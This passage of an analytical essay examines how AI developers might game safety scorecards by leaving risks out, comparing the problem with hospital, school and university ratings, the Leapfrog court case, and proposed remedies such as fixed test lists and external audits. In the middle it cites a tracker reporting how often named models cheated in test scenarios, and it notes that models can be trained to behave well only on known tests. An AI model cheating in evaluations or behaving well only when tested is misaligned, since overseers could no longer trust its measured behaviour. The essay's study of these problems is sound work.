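Outsiders can already check timing and published reasons wherever an AI company keeps its old frameworks online. They can also examine some excluded cases by testing a public model for a danger its developer left out. If the model does as well on that test as on the dangers the company reported, the exclusion can't have improved the company's record much. Outsiders can't yet check for clustering, because few companies disclose how much computing they use.

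Dropping a weak category is little evidence of gaming until a company has done it several times. If an honest company is equally likely to drop a category above or below its own average score, five exclusions would all fall below the average about 3% of the time, but a single exclusion would do so half the time. Most companies have dropped only one or two categories. OpenAI's mixed record counts against gaming, because it dropped persuasion and also a search for unknown risks that would have earned it credit.

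Several patterns together can make a reasonable case that a company is gaming a scorecard. If an observer starts by putting the chance of gaming at 20%, the middle of Bevan and Hood's range, seeing a pattern that is three times as likely in a gaming company as in an honest one raises it to 43%. A second, independent pattern of the same strength raises it to 69%. Often the patterns won't be independent, since a hurried rewrite of a framework could produce both awkward timing and missing reasons.

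A poor match between a company's rating and its conduct isn't evidence of gaming, because the rating may simply be bad. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that firms to which the rater KLD assigned more environmental "concerns" later polluted slightly more, but that KLD's environmental "strengths" did not accurately predict pollution or breaches of the rules. KLD also didn't make the best use of public data, a shortcoming that could arise without any action by the rated firms.

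### What to expect from AI companies

The older cases support four predictions that evidence could overturn.

Unpublished safety results will be worse, on average, than published ones for the same model and type of danger. This prediction follows from the theory of disclosure and from the behaviour of American doctors' practices. An auditor with a full list of a company's tests could check it. If unpublished results were as good as published ones at most leading companies, the prediction would be wrong, and readers could worry much less about selective reporting.

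After December 2027, some providers of hiring tools will describe them in ways that keep them out of the EU's high-risk tier, without changing what the tools do. A fair guess is that this will be true of at least 7% of the tools that providers declare exempt or don't register, 7% being the low end of Bevan and Hood's range. A national authority could draw 100 of these tools at random and run them on sample applications. If the true share were 7%, the authority would have only about a 3% chance of finding two or fewer that score or rank applicants, so a result that low would be strong evidence against the prediction.

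When a law or scorecard names a new risk, companies will list it in their frameworks well before they can show much work on it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have already listed manipulation while calling their approach to it exploratory. This prediction would be wrong if, within a year of adding a risk, most companies had published a threshold for it, a test result, and the decision they based on that result.

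The last prediction applies if a government or a large customer starts to demand a minimum grade on a scorecard. Companies just short of that grade will then narrow their scope more than companies far above or below it, just as Texas schools exempted more pupils when doing so could change their rating. If companies narrowed their scope equally regardless of their distance from the required grade, or dropped their strong categories as often as their weak ones, a cause other than gaming would be more likely. The Index covers only nine companies, with perhaps two or three near any given grade, so testing this could take several editions.

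## How can raters and regulators remove the reward for narrowing scope?

A company gains from leaving something out when the rater lets it choose what counts, or scores the missing item better than the true value would. Remedies therefore either take that choice away from the company or change the consequences of leaving something out. Hospitals, schools and universities have tried most of these remedies, and each has created an incentive to game something else.

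### Fixing the scope in advance

The most direct remedy is for the rater to write the list of risks, set the weights and run the tests. Every company then faces the same tests, even on risks its own framework leaves out. The security startup Gray Swan does this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December 2026. It put every model through the same 25 scenarios and measured how often each model cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

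Gray Swan also chose which models to test. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If Google could have entered just one model, it could have shown only the 8.0% figure.

Developers who know the 25 scenarios on a fixed list can train their models to behave well in those and neglect whatever the rater left out. The rater can replace some scenarios in each edition and keep others secret, but then a change in a company's score may only reflect a change in the test, and a company that disputes its result can't easily check it. The rater's mistakes in choosing what to test also affect every company's score. For instance, a low cheating rate is no evidence that a model would refuse to help with a biological weapon.

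### Setting a floor on participation

The No Child Left Behind Act made American schools count pupils with disabilities and test at least 95% of all pupils and 95% of each sufficiently large group. A school that tested fewer failed, regardless of its results. The Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced it in 2015, included the 95% minimum in the calculation of results. States must divide the number of proficient pupils by the number tested or by 95% of the number who should have been tested, whichever is greater. Suppose 60 of a school's 100 pupils would pass, and 20 who would fail stay at home. The pass rate among those tested is 75%, but the official rate is 60 out of 95, or 63%.

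The remaining 5% can still be enough to change a rating. In the earlier Texas example, a school with 40 low-income pupils got over an 80% threshold by exempting two who would have failed. Two is exactly 5% of 40, so the floor would have allowed those exemptions.

A floor can also penalize a school for other people's decisions. In 2015, parents in New York State kept about one in five eligible pupils out of the state tests, mostly in protest at the tests. Head teachers could do little about that. But exempting parental refusals would give schools a reason to encourage the parents of weak pupils to refuse.

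A 95% requirement is clear for schools because they have an enrolment register. AI companies have no equivalent, and whether a minimum worked would depend on what it counted. If a regulator required safety reports for 95% of a company's models, a company with 20 minor models and one dangerous one could report on the 20 and pass. Weighting models by the computing used to run them would be better, because it would give weight to an unreleased model that staff use heavily. It would still miss a dangerous model that only a few people use, and the company would have to supply the figures.

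### Ending selection

Britain went further in its 2021 research assessment, the Research Excellence Framework, by requiring universities to submit everyone with "significant responsibility for research". The number of researchers submitted rose from about 52,000 in 2014 to about 76,000, counting part-timers as fractions.

Departments then chose which publications to submit rather than which researchers. They had to submit an average of 2.5 publications per researcher, with at least one and no more than five from each. In the department described earlier, six researchers produce work averaging 3.5 stars and four produce work averaging 2. To reach its required 25 publications, it can submit one from each of the weaker four and 21 from the stronger six, for an average of 3.26. Submitting an equal number from everyone would give 2.9, and leaving out the weaker four, as the old rules allowed,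 would give 3.5. In this example, the reform removes about two-fifths of the advantage gained by selective submission.

Universities could also change who counted as a researcher. Staff on teaching-only contracts were outside the assessment, and the share of academics on these contracts rose from roughly a quarter in the mid-2010s to roughly a third by 2021. Some universities may have moved people with weak publication records onto them before the deadline. But growing student numbers also created a need for more teaching, so the increase doesn't show how many moves were related to the assessment. For the academics affected, a forced change of contract was worse than being left out of the assessment, because it took away their research time.

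AI companies would probably react similarly to a rule that required a full report on every frontier model. They could no longer choose which frontier models to report on, so they would have more reason to say that a model isn't a frontier model. OpenAI had already given that reason for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card.

### Ignoring a label that is easy to change

England's newer hospital mortality indicator does not adjust for palliative care coding, which distorted the older ratio. NHS Digital's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* explains that this is because hospital trusts vary considerably in how they record palliative care. NHS Digital instead publishes the share of each trust's stays and deaths that carry a palliative code, so readers can account for the coding themselves.

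In the earlier example, a hospital lowered its ratio from 110 to 98 by relabelling 20 of the 110 patients who had died. Under the newer rule, the relabelling would leave the ratio at 110 and draw attention to the hospital by raising its published share of deaths with a palliative code by 18 percentage points.

The drawback is that trusts with many dying patients look more dangerous than they are, which is why Telstra kept the label in the older ratio. A reader can correct for this by looking at both figures, but newspapers will usually print only one in their league tables.

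Hospitals can also change what enters the data. NHS Digital notes that several trusts now record same-day emergency patients in a different dataset, and that this may raise their mortality figure. Suppose a trust has 100 deaths against 100 expected, and its same-day patients account for two of the actual deaths and five of the expected ones. Without them the trust has 98 deaths against 95 expected, and its ratio rises from 100 to 103. This change in scope makes the trust look worse, so nobody would suspect gaming, but it makes trusts just as hard to compare. NHS Digital handles such problems by naming the affected trusts. It lists three with missing records and 13 with many invalid diagnosis codes, and asks readers to treat their figures with caution.

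An AI rater could apply one set of requirements to every model the public can use, even if the company calls it a "preview" or a "minor update", and publish how often each company uses each label. If one company called 60% of its releases previews and its rivals did so for only 10% of theirs, readers would know to examine that company's previews more closely.

### Showing how much is missing

When a rater doesn't know a score, it can report the lowest and highest values that the overall score could take. The hypothetical company from the earlier examples published 80, 70 and 60 in three of five equally weighted categories, and left out weight theft and loss of control. If both missing scores were 0, its overall score would be 210/5, or 42. If both were 100, it would be 410/5, or 82. In general, if a company discloses a share *c* of the total weight and averages *k* on what it discloses:

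lowest possible score = *ck*

highest possible score = *ck* + 100(1 − *c*)

The gap between the two depends only on coverage. With 60% coverage it is always 40 points, however good the published results are.

| What the company leaves out | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52 | 52 |
| Loss of control (true score 20) | 48 | 68 |
| Cyberattacks (true score 80) | 36 | 56 |
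| Loss of control and weight theft (true scores 20 and 30) | 42 | 82 |

The true score of 52 lies within every range, so the rater never publishes anything false. The rater also doesn't have to guess why the company kept quiet.

Bounds are less useful for ranking. A fully transparent company with a score of 60 might be better or worse than one whose score is somewhere between 42 and 82. Readers who want a single number will be tempted to use the midpoint, 62, in which case the second company gains 10 points from its omissions. Ranking companies by their lowest possible score would remove that gain, but it would produce the same ranking as scoring omissions as zero.

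The rater can narrow the range with its own evidence. If outside tests of the public model put its loss-of-control score between 10 and 40, the company's overall range shrinks from 42–82 to 44–70. Bounds can't help when a company reclassifies failed test runs, because no category is then missing a score.

A rater can also show what is missing without calculating anything. Reuel and colleagues built a tool that collects what companies and outsiders have published about each AI evaluation into one standard record, leaving a field empty when it finds nothing. For the median benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation fields were filled. When a developer and an outside party had reported the same result, the developers' reports filled none of the basic fields needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' reports filled 16.6%. Readers can also use the tool to trace a headline score to the part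 of the test it came from, which would expose some selective averaging. Because the tool draws on existing sources, nobody has to take part, but an empty field may mean only that the information is somewhere the tool didn't look.

### Asking for reasons, and registering exemptions

SaferAI gives companies credit for good reasons to exclude a risk, which protects those that exclude risks honestly. But reasons are easy to write, and if raters reward them generously, companies will have their lawyers write a paragraph for every missing risk. Raters will then struggle to tell a considered judgement from an excuse.

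A company that publishes its criteria for including a risk before it tests a model can't fit them to the results. A rater could give full credit only if the company stated its reasons, and the evidence that would change its mind, before testing. The rater would need to give partial credit for later reasons, to be fair to a company that honestly changed its view after learning from its tests.

Public registers let competitors and journalists see and challenge a provider's claim that its system is exempt, and sometimes the reasons for it. The EU's database of self-exempted systems will do this, but only for providers that accept that their system is on the law's high-risk list. New York has no such register.

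A regulator can close that gap by requiring an answer from everyone in a defined population, including those who answer no. New York City could require every employer above a certain size to state each year whether it uses software to score or rank applicants and, if it does, to explain any claim that the law doesn't apply. Thousands of employers with nothing to hide would have to fill in a form, but the city would have a total against which to compare the number that comply. An employer that used such a tool and denied it would be making a false statement, which is much easier to prove than an overly generous reading of "substantially assist".

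### Leapfrog and the limits of penalising silence

A rater that can't require an answer may penalize organizations that don't give one. The Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit that grades hospitals from A to F twice a year, did this in 2024 and lost in court.

The ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2026) describes Leapfrog's method, which used ten measures from Medicare data and twelve from its own voluntary survey. If a hospital didn't answer the survey, Leapfrog imputed its scores on four of the survey measures: computerised drug orders, barcodes for giving medicines, doctors in intensive care, and hand hygiene. Until 2024, it first looked for the hospital's own older score, going back two years or more. If it found none, it used the average of similar hospitals for every measure except intensive care. This let hospitals that ignored the survey benefit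 from the good results of those that answered.

In autumn 2024 Leapfrog began to look back only two rounds, or one year, for a hospital's earlier score. If it found none, it gave the hospital the lowest score that any participating hospital had received on each of four measures. These four scores added up to 60 out of 400. Leapfrog also left three other survey measures out of these hospitals' grades and spread their weight over the rest, so the four imputed scores counted for 31% of the grade instead of 24%.

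Five South Florida hospitals owned by Tenet Healthcare had stopped answering the survey during the pandemic. Their grades fell from three Cs and two Ds in spring 2024 to three Fs and two Ds that autumn. They sued in April 2025.

On 6 March 2026 Judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled that the grades were unfair and deceptive under Florida's consumer protection law. Much of the ruling, which accompanies the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Civil Docketing Notice* (2026), concerns how Leapfrog described the grades. Leapfrog told patients on its website that a grade reflected safety, "not whether they complete the Leapfrog Survey". A footnote disclosed that Leapfrog had assigned a score to reflect missing information, but one expert needed 23 clicks to reach the footnote. Only about 3% of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened the document that explained the method.

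Judge Middlebrooks also concluded that Leapfrog had meant to force hospitals to take part. A member of its expert panel had written in an email that if the goal was to penalise non-participants, "you might as well do so in a clear and unmistakable manner". Leapfrog sold licences to its data, and the judge thought it had sacrificed the accuracy of its grades in pursuit of more revenue.

The penalty may well have raised participation, which went from 73% to 79% after the change. But participation had already risen to 73% from 64% in 2023, and the ruling doesn't separate the penalty's effect from whatever caused that earlier increase.

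Leapfrog defended the low scores with Grossman's argument about the apple seller, that those who keep quiet probably have something to hide. Middlebrooks accepted that imputation could be sound in general but found no persuasive evidence for Leapfrog's version. Leapfrog had not analysed whether non-participants performed worse on the four imputed measures. Its chief executive, Leah Binder, testified that the survey took two weeks of staff time, which gave hospitals a reason to skip it other than hiding poor results. When the five hospitals last took part, in 2021, they scored 370 out of 400 on the four measures, slightly above the 362 that participants averaged in spring 2025. They had nothing to hide if they were still performing that well, but they might have got worse since 2021.

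Leapfrog could have tested its assumption on the hospitals that returned to the survey after the change. If they scored far below the others, that would support a low imputed value. If they scored near the average, 60 out of 400 was much too harsh.

Whether the penalty lowered the five hospitals' grades is still disputed. Leapfrog's expert removed the four imputed scores, spread their weight over the other measures and found that the hospitals still did badly. The hospitals' expert filled in average scores for all seven missing process measures and reached a different conclusion. Middlebrooks found neither answer decisive, though he thought the fall in grades after the change supported the hospitals. He did not need to settle the question, because he thought Leapfrog's presentation of the grades was deceptive even if the hospitals were poor performers. In *Statement from Leapfrog President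 and CEO Leah Binder* (2026), Binder accused him of ignoring "a mountain of evidence" from Medicare and Leapfrog that the hospitals were harming patients. Stet News made a similar point in its headline, *Tenet's 5-star court victory belies 1-star federal ratings* (2026).

### What happened after the ruling

Middlebrooks ordered Leapfrog to withdraw the five hospitals' last three grades and to tell everyone who had licensed those grades about the ruling. He also barred it from grading those hospitals by any method that marks them down for not supplying data. The order covers only these five, according to Bloomberg Law's corrected report, *Leapfrog Barred from Grading Five Florida Hospitals* (2026). Leapfrog voluntarily went further and withdrew the grades of nearly 500 non-participants, according to Hoodline's *Palm Beach Judge Smacks Down Leapfrog Grades in Win for Tenet* (2026). Binder told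 Fierce Healthcare, for *Leapfrog ordered to remove safety grades for 5 Tenet hospitals*, that Leapfrog would not use different methods for different hospitals.

A hospital that expects a bad grade can now avoid one by not answering, but so far there is no sign of a rush to do so. Leapfrog graded about 2,400 hospitals in spring 2026 (Southwick, 2026, *Leapfrog Group's legal battle over hospital report cards*) and left about 450 ungraded. That November it graded 2,366 and listed 447 as "Grade Not Assigned" (Castro, 2026, *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital*). Binder had promised that a new method would let Leapfrog grade every hospital by the autumn, but about one in six still had no grade. Some of those may lack one for reasons other than not answering.

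Leapfrog's main argument now is that the First Amendment protects its grades as expert opinion. Binder warns that if a business can sue over a rating that harms it, credit agencies, consumer magazines and review sites are all at risk. The hospitals argue that Leapfrog presented a penalty as a measurement. Both could be partly right, since a rater may have the right to publish a harsh opinion and still mislead people about its basis. STAT (2026) reports that the case has divided hospital safety specialists, with some fully supporting Leapfrog and others wanting it to do better.

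On 17 June 2026 Middlebrooks rejected Leapfrog's motion asking him to reconsider his ruling against it, as Twenter (2026) explained in *Leapfrog's bid to undo safety grade ruling rejected, $10.5M fee fight deferred*. He also postponed deciding the hospitals' request that Leapfrog pay $10.5 million in legal fees. WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* called the motion an appeal, but a trial judge can't decide an appeal against his own ruling.

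Leapfrog's appeal is still open. The Leapfrog Group (2026) filed its opening brief on 10 September, and large news organisations backed it later that month (Law360, *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute*). A decision is unlikely before 2027, because the hospitals had until 13 November to respond and Leapfrog had until 18 December to reply (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, *Good Samaritan Medical Center, Inc., et al v. Leapfrog Group*, 2026).

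Leapfrog faces a second case. In November 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued Leapfrog and Binder in state court, alleging that they had misled consumers by giving hospitals the lowest possible scores without any data to support them (Gay, 2026, *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades*). He sued after some Florida hospitals received failing scores because they had not taken part in the survey (LaPointe, 2026, *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over ‘bogus’ hospital grades*).

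### What the ruling means for AI raters

The ruling does not require any AI rater to change its method. One trial judge issued it under one state's law in a case about five hospitals, and the appeals court may overturn it. Even if it stands, most of its reasoning depends on what Leapfrog told the public.

SaferAI's zero rule is probably the easier kind to defend. SaferAI scores what a company's policy contains, so a zero accurately records that a commitment is missing. The rule would become more like Leapfrog's practice if SaferAI presented the total as a measure of how safe the company's models are. The Future of Life Institute is somewhat more open to criticism, because it presents its Index as an assessment of safety, and four companies got an F for risk assessment largely because reviewers found nothing to assess. But the institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell from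 poor practice. Printing "no evidence published" beside such an F would make the grade easier to defend and more useful to readers.

In parts of the ruling, Middlebrooks went further. He thought that even a zero would wrongly suggest that a hospital performed badly, when all anyone knew was that it had not taken part. If other courts adopted that view, a rater could no longer safely lower a company's overall safety grade for failing to disclose something. It could still publish a range such as 42 to 82, or a separate grade for disclosure, because a statement like "This company has published no test for loss of control" is true whatever the test would have found.

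The cost of a lawsuit may influence raters more than the law does. A claim for $10.5 million in fees would frighten most small research groups, and the companies they rate are among the richest in the world. A rater might soften a justified grade to avoid a lawsuit.

A legislature can give regulators a right to companies' data. Middlebrooks objected that a private watchdog had no such right to the hospitals' data and so could not punish them for withholding it. California created a duty to report on new frontier models, and fining a company for breaching that duty does not require guessing what the report would have contained.

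### Auditing what companies don't publish

The remedies described so far work best when someone outside the company knows what it left out, and an auditor with access to its internal records could find out. If the company ran six tests for loss of control and published two, the auditor would see the other four. If it reclassified 50 failed runs as software faults, the auditor could read the logs to check whether the faults were real.

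Brundage and colleagues set out the most detailed proposal of this kind in January 2026. Their auditors would have access to the inner workings of a company's models, its training processes, its governance documents and records of how it divides its computing power, and could interview staff. They would check the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would choose their own measures and could widen the audit's scope if they found something worrying.

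The proposed scope has four parts: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. It covers the whole company, including models that only staff use. This is much broader than most companies' frameworks, few of which mention social effects. Harm that an authorised military customer causes on purpose doesn't fit easily under any of the four parts.

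Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit to tell readers how much confidence to place in one. The first, which they recommend as a minimum for frontier AI, matches the best of current practice. It relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly concerns a particular system. The second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, gives auditors more access and looks at the company as a whole. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. An audit in the near future would therefore make selective reporting much harder but could still fail to catch a company determined to hide something.

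Audits also raise the problem of who sets the scope, because the company usually pays the auditor and can look for a lenient one. The New York audit that used random numbers as scores shows how poor an audit can be. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties, standardising audit contracts so that companies can't shop around, and making people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want a body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain business from the plan, though they also know the most about how such assessments go wrong.

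The public would often see only a summary or a redacted report, because some findings could help attackers or competitors. A company could then advertise a clean audit of its chatbot without mentioning that nobody had examined its internal models. Brundage and colleagues would have every report state its scope and level of assurance, and would treat its conclusions as out of date once the facts behind them changed. If a company releases a new model every few weeks, a report's conclusions could be out of date before most readers see it.
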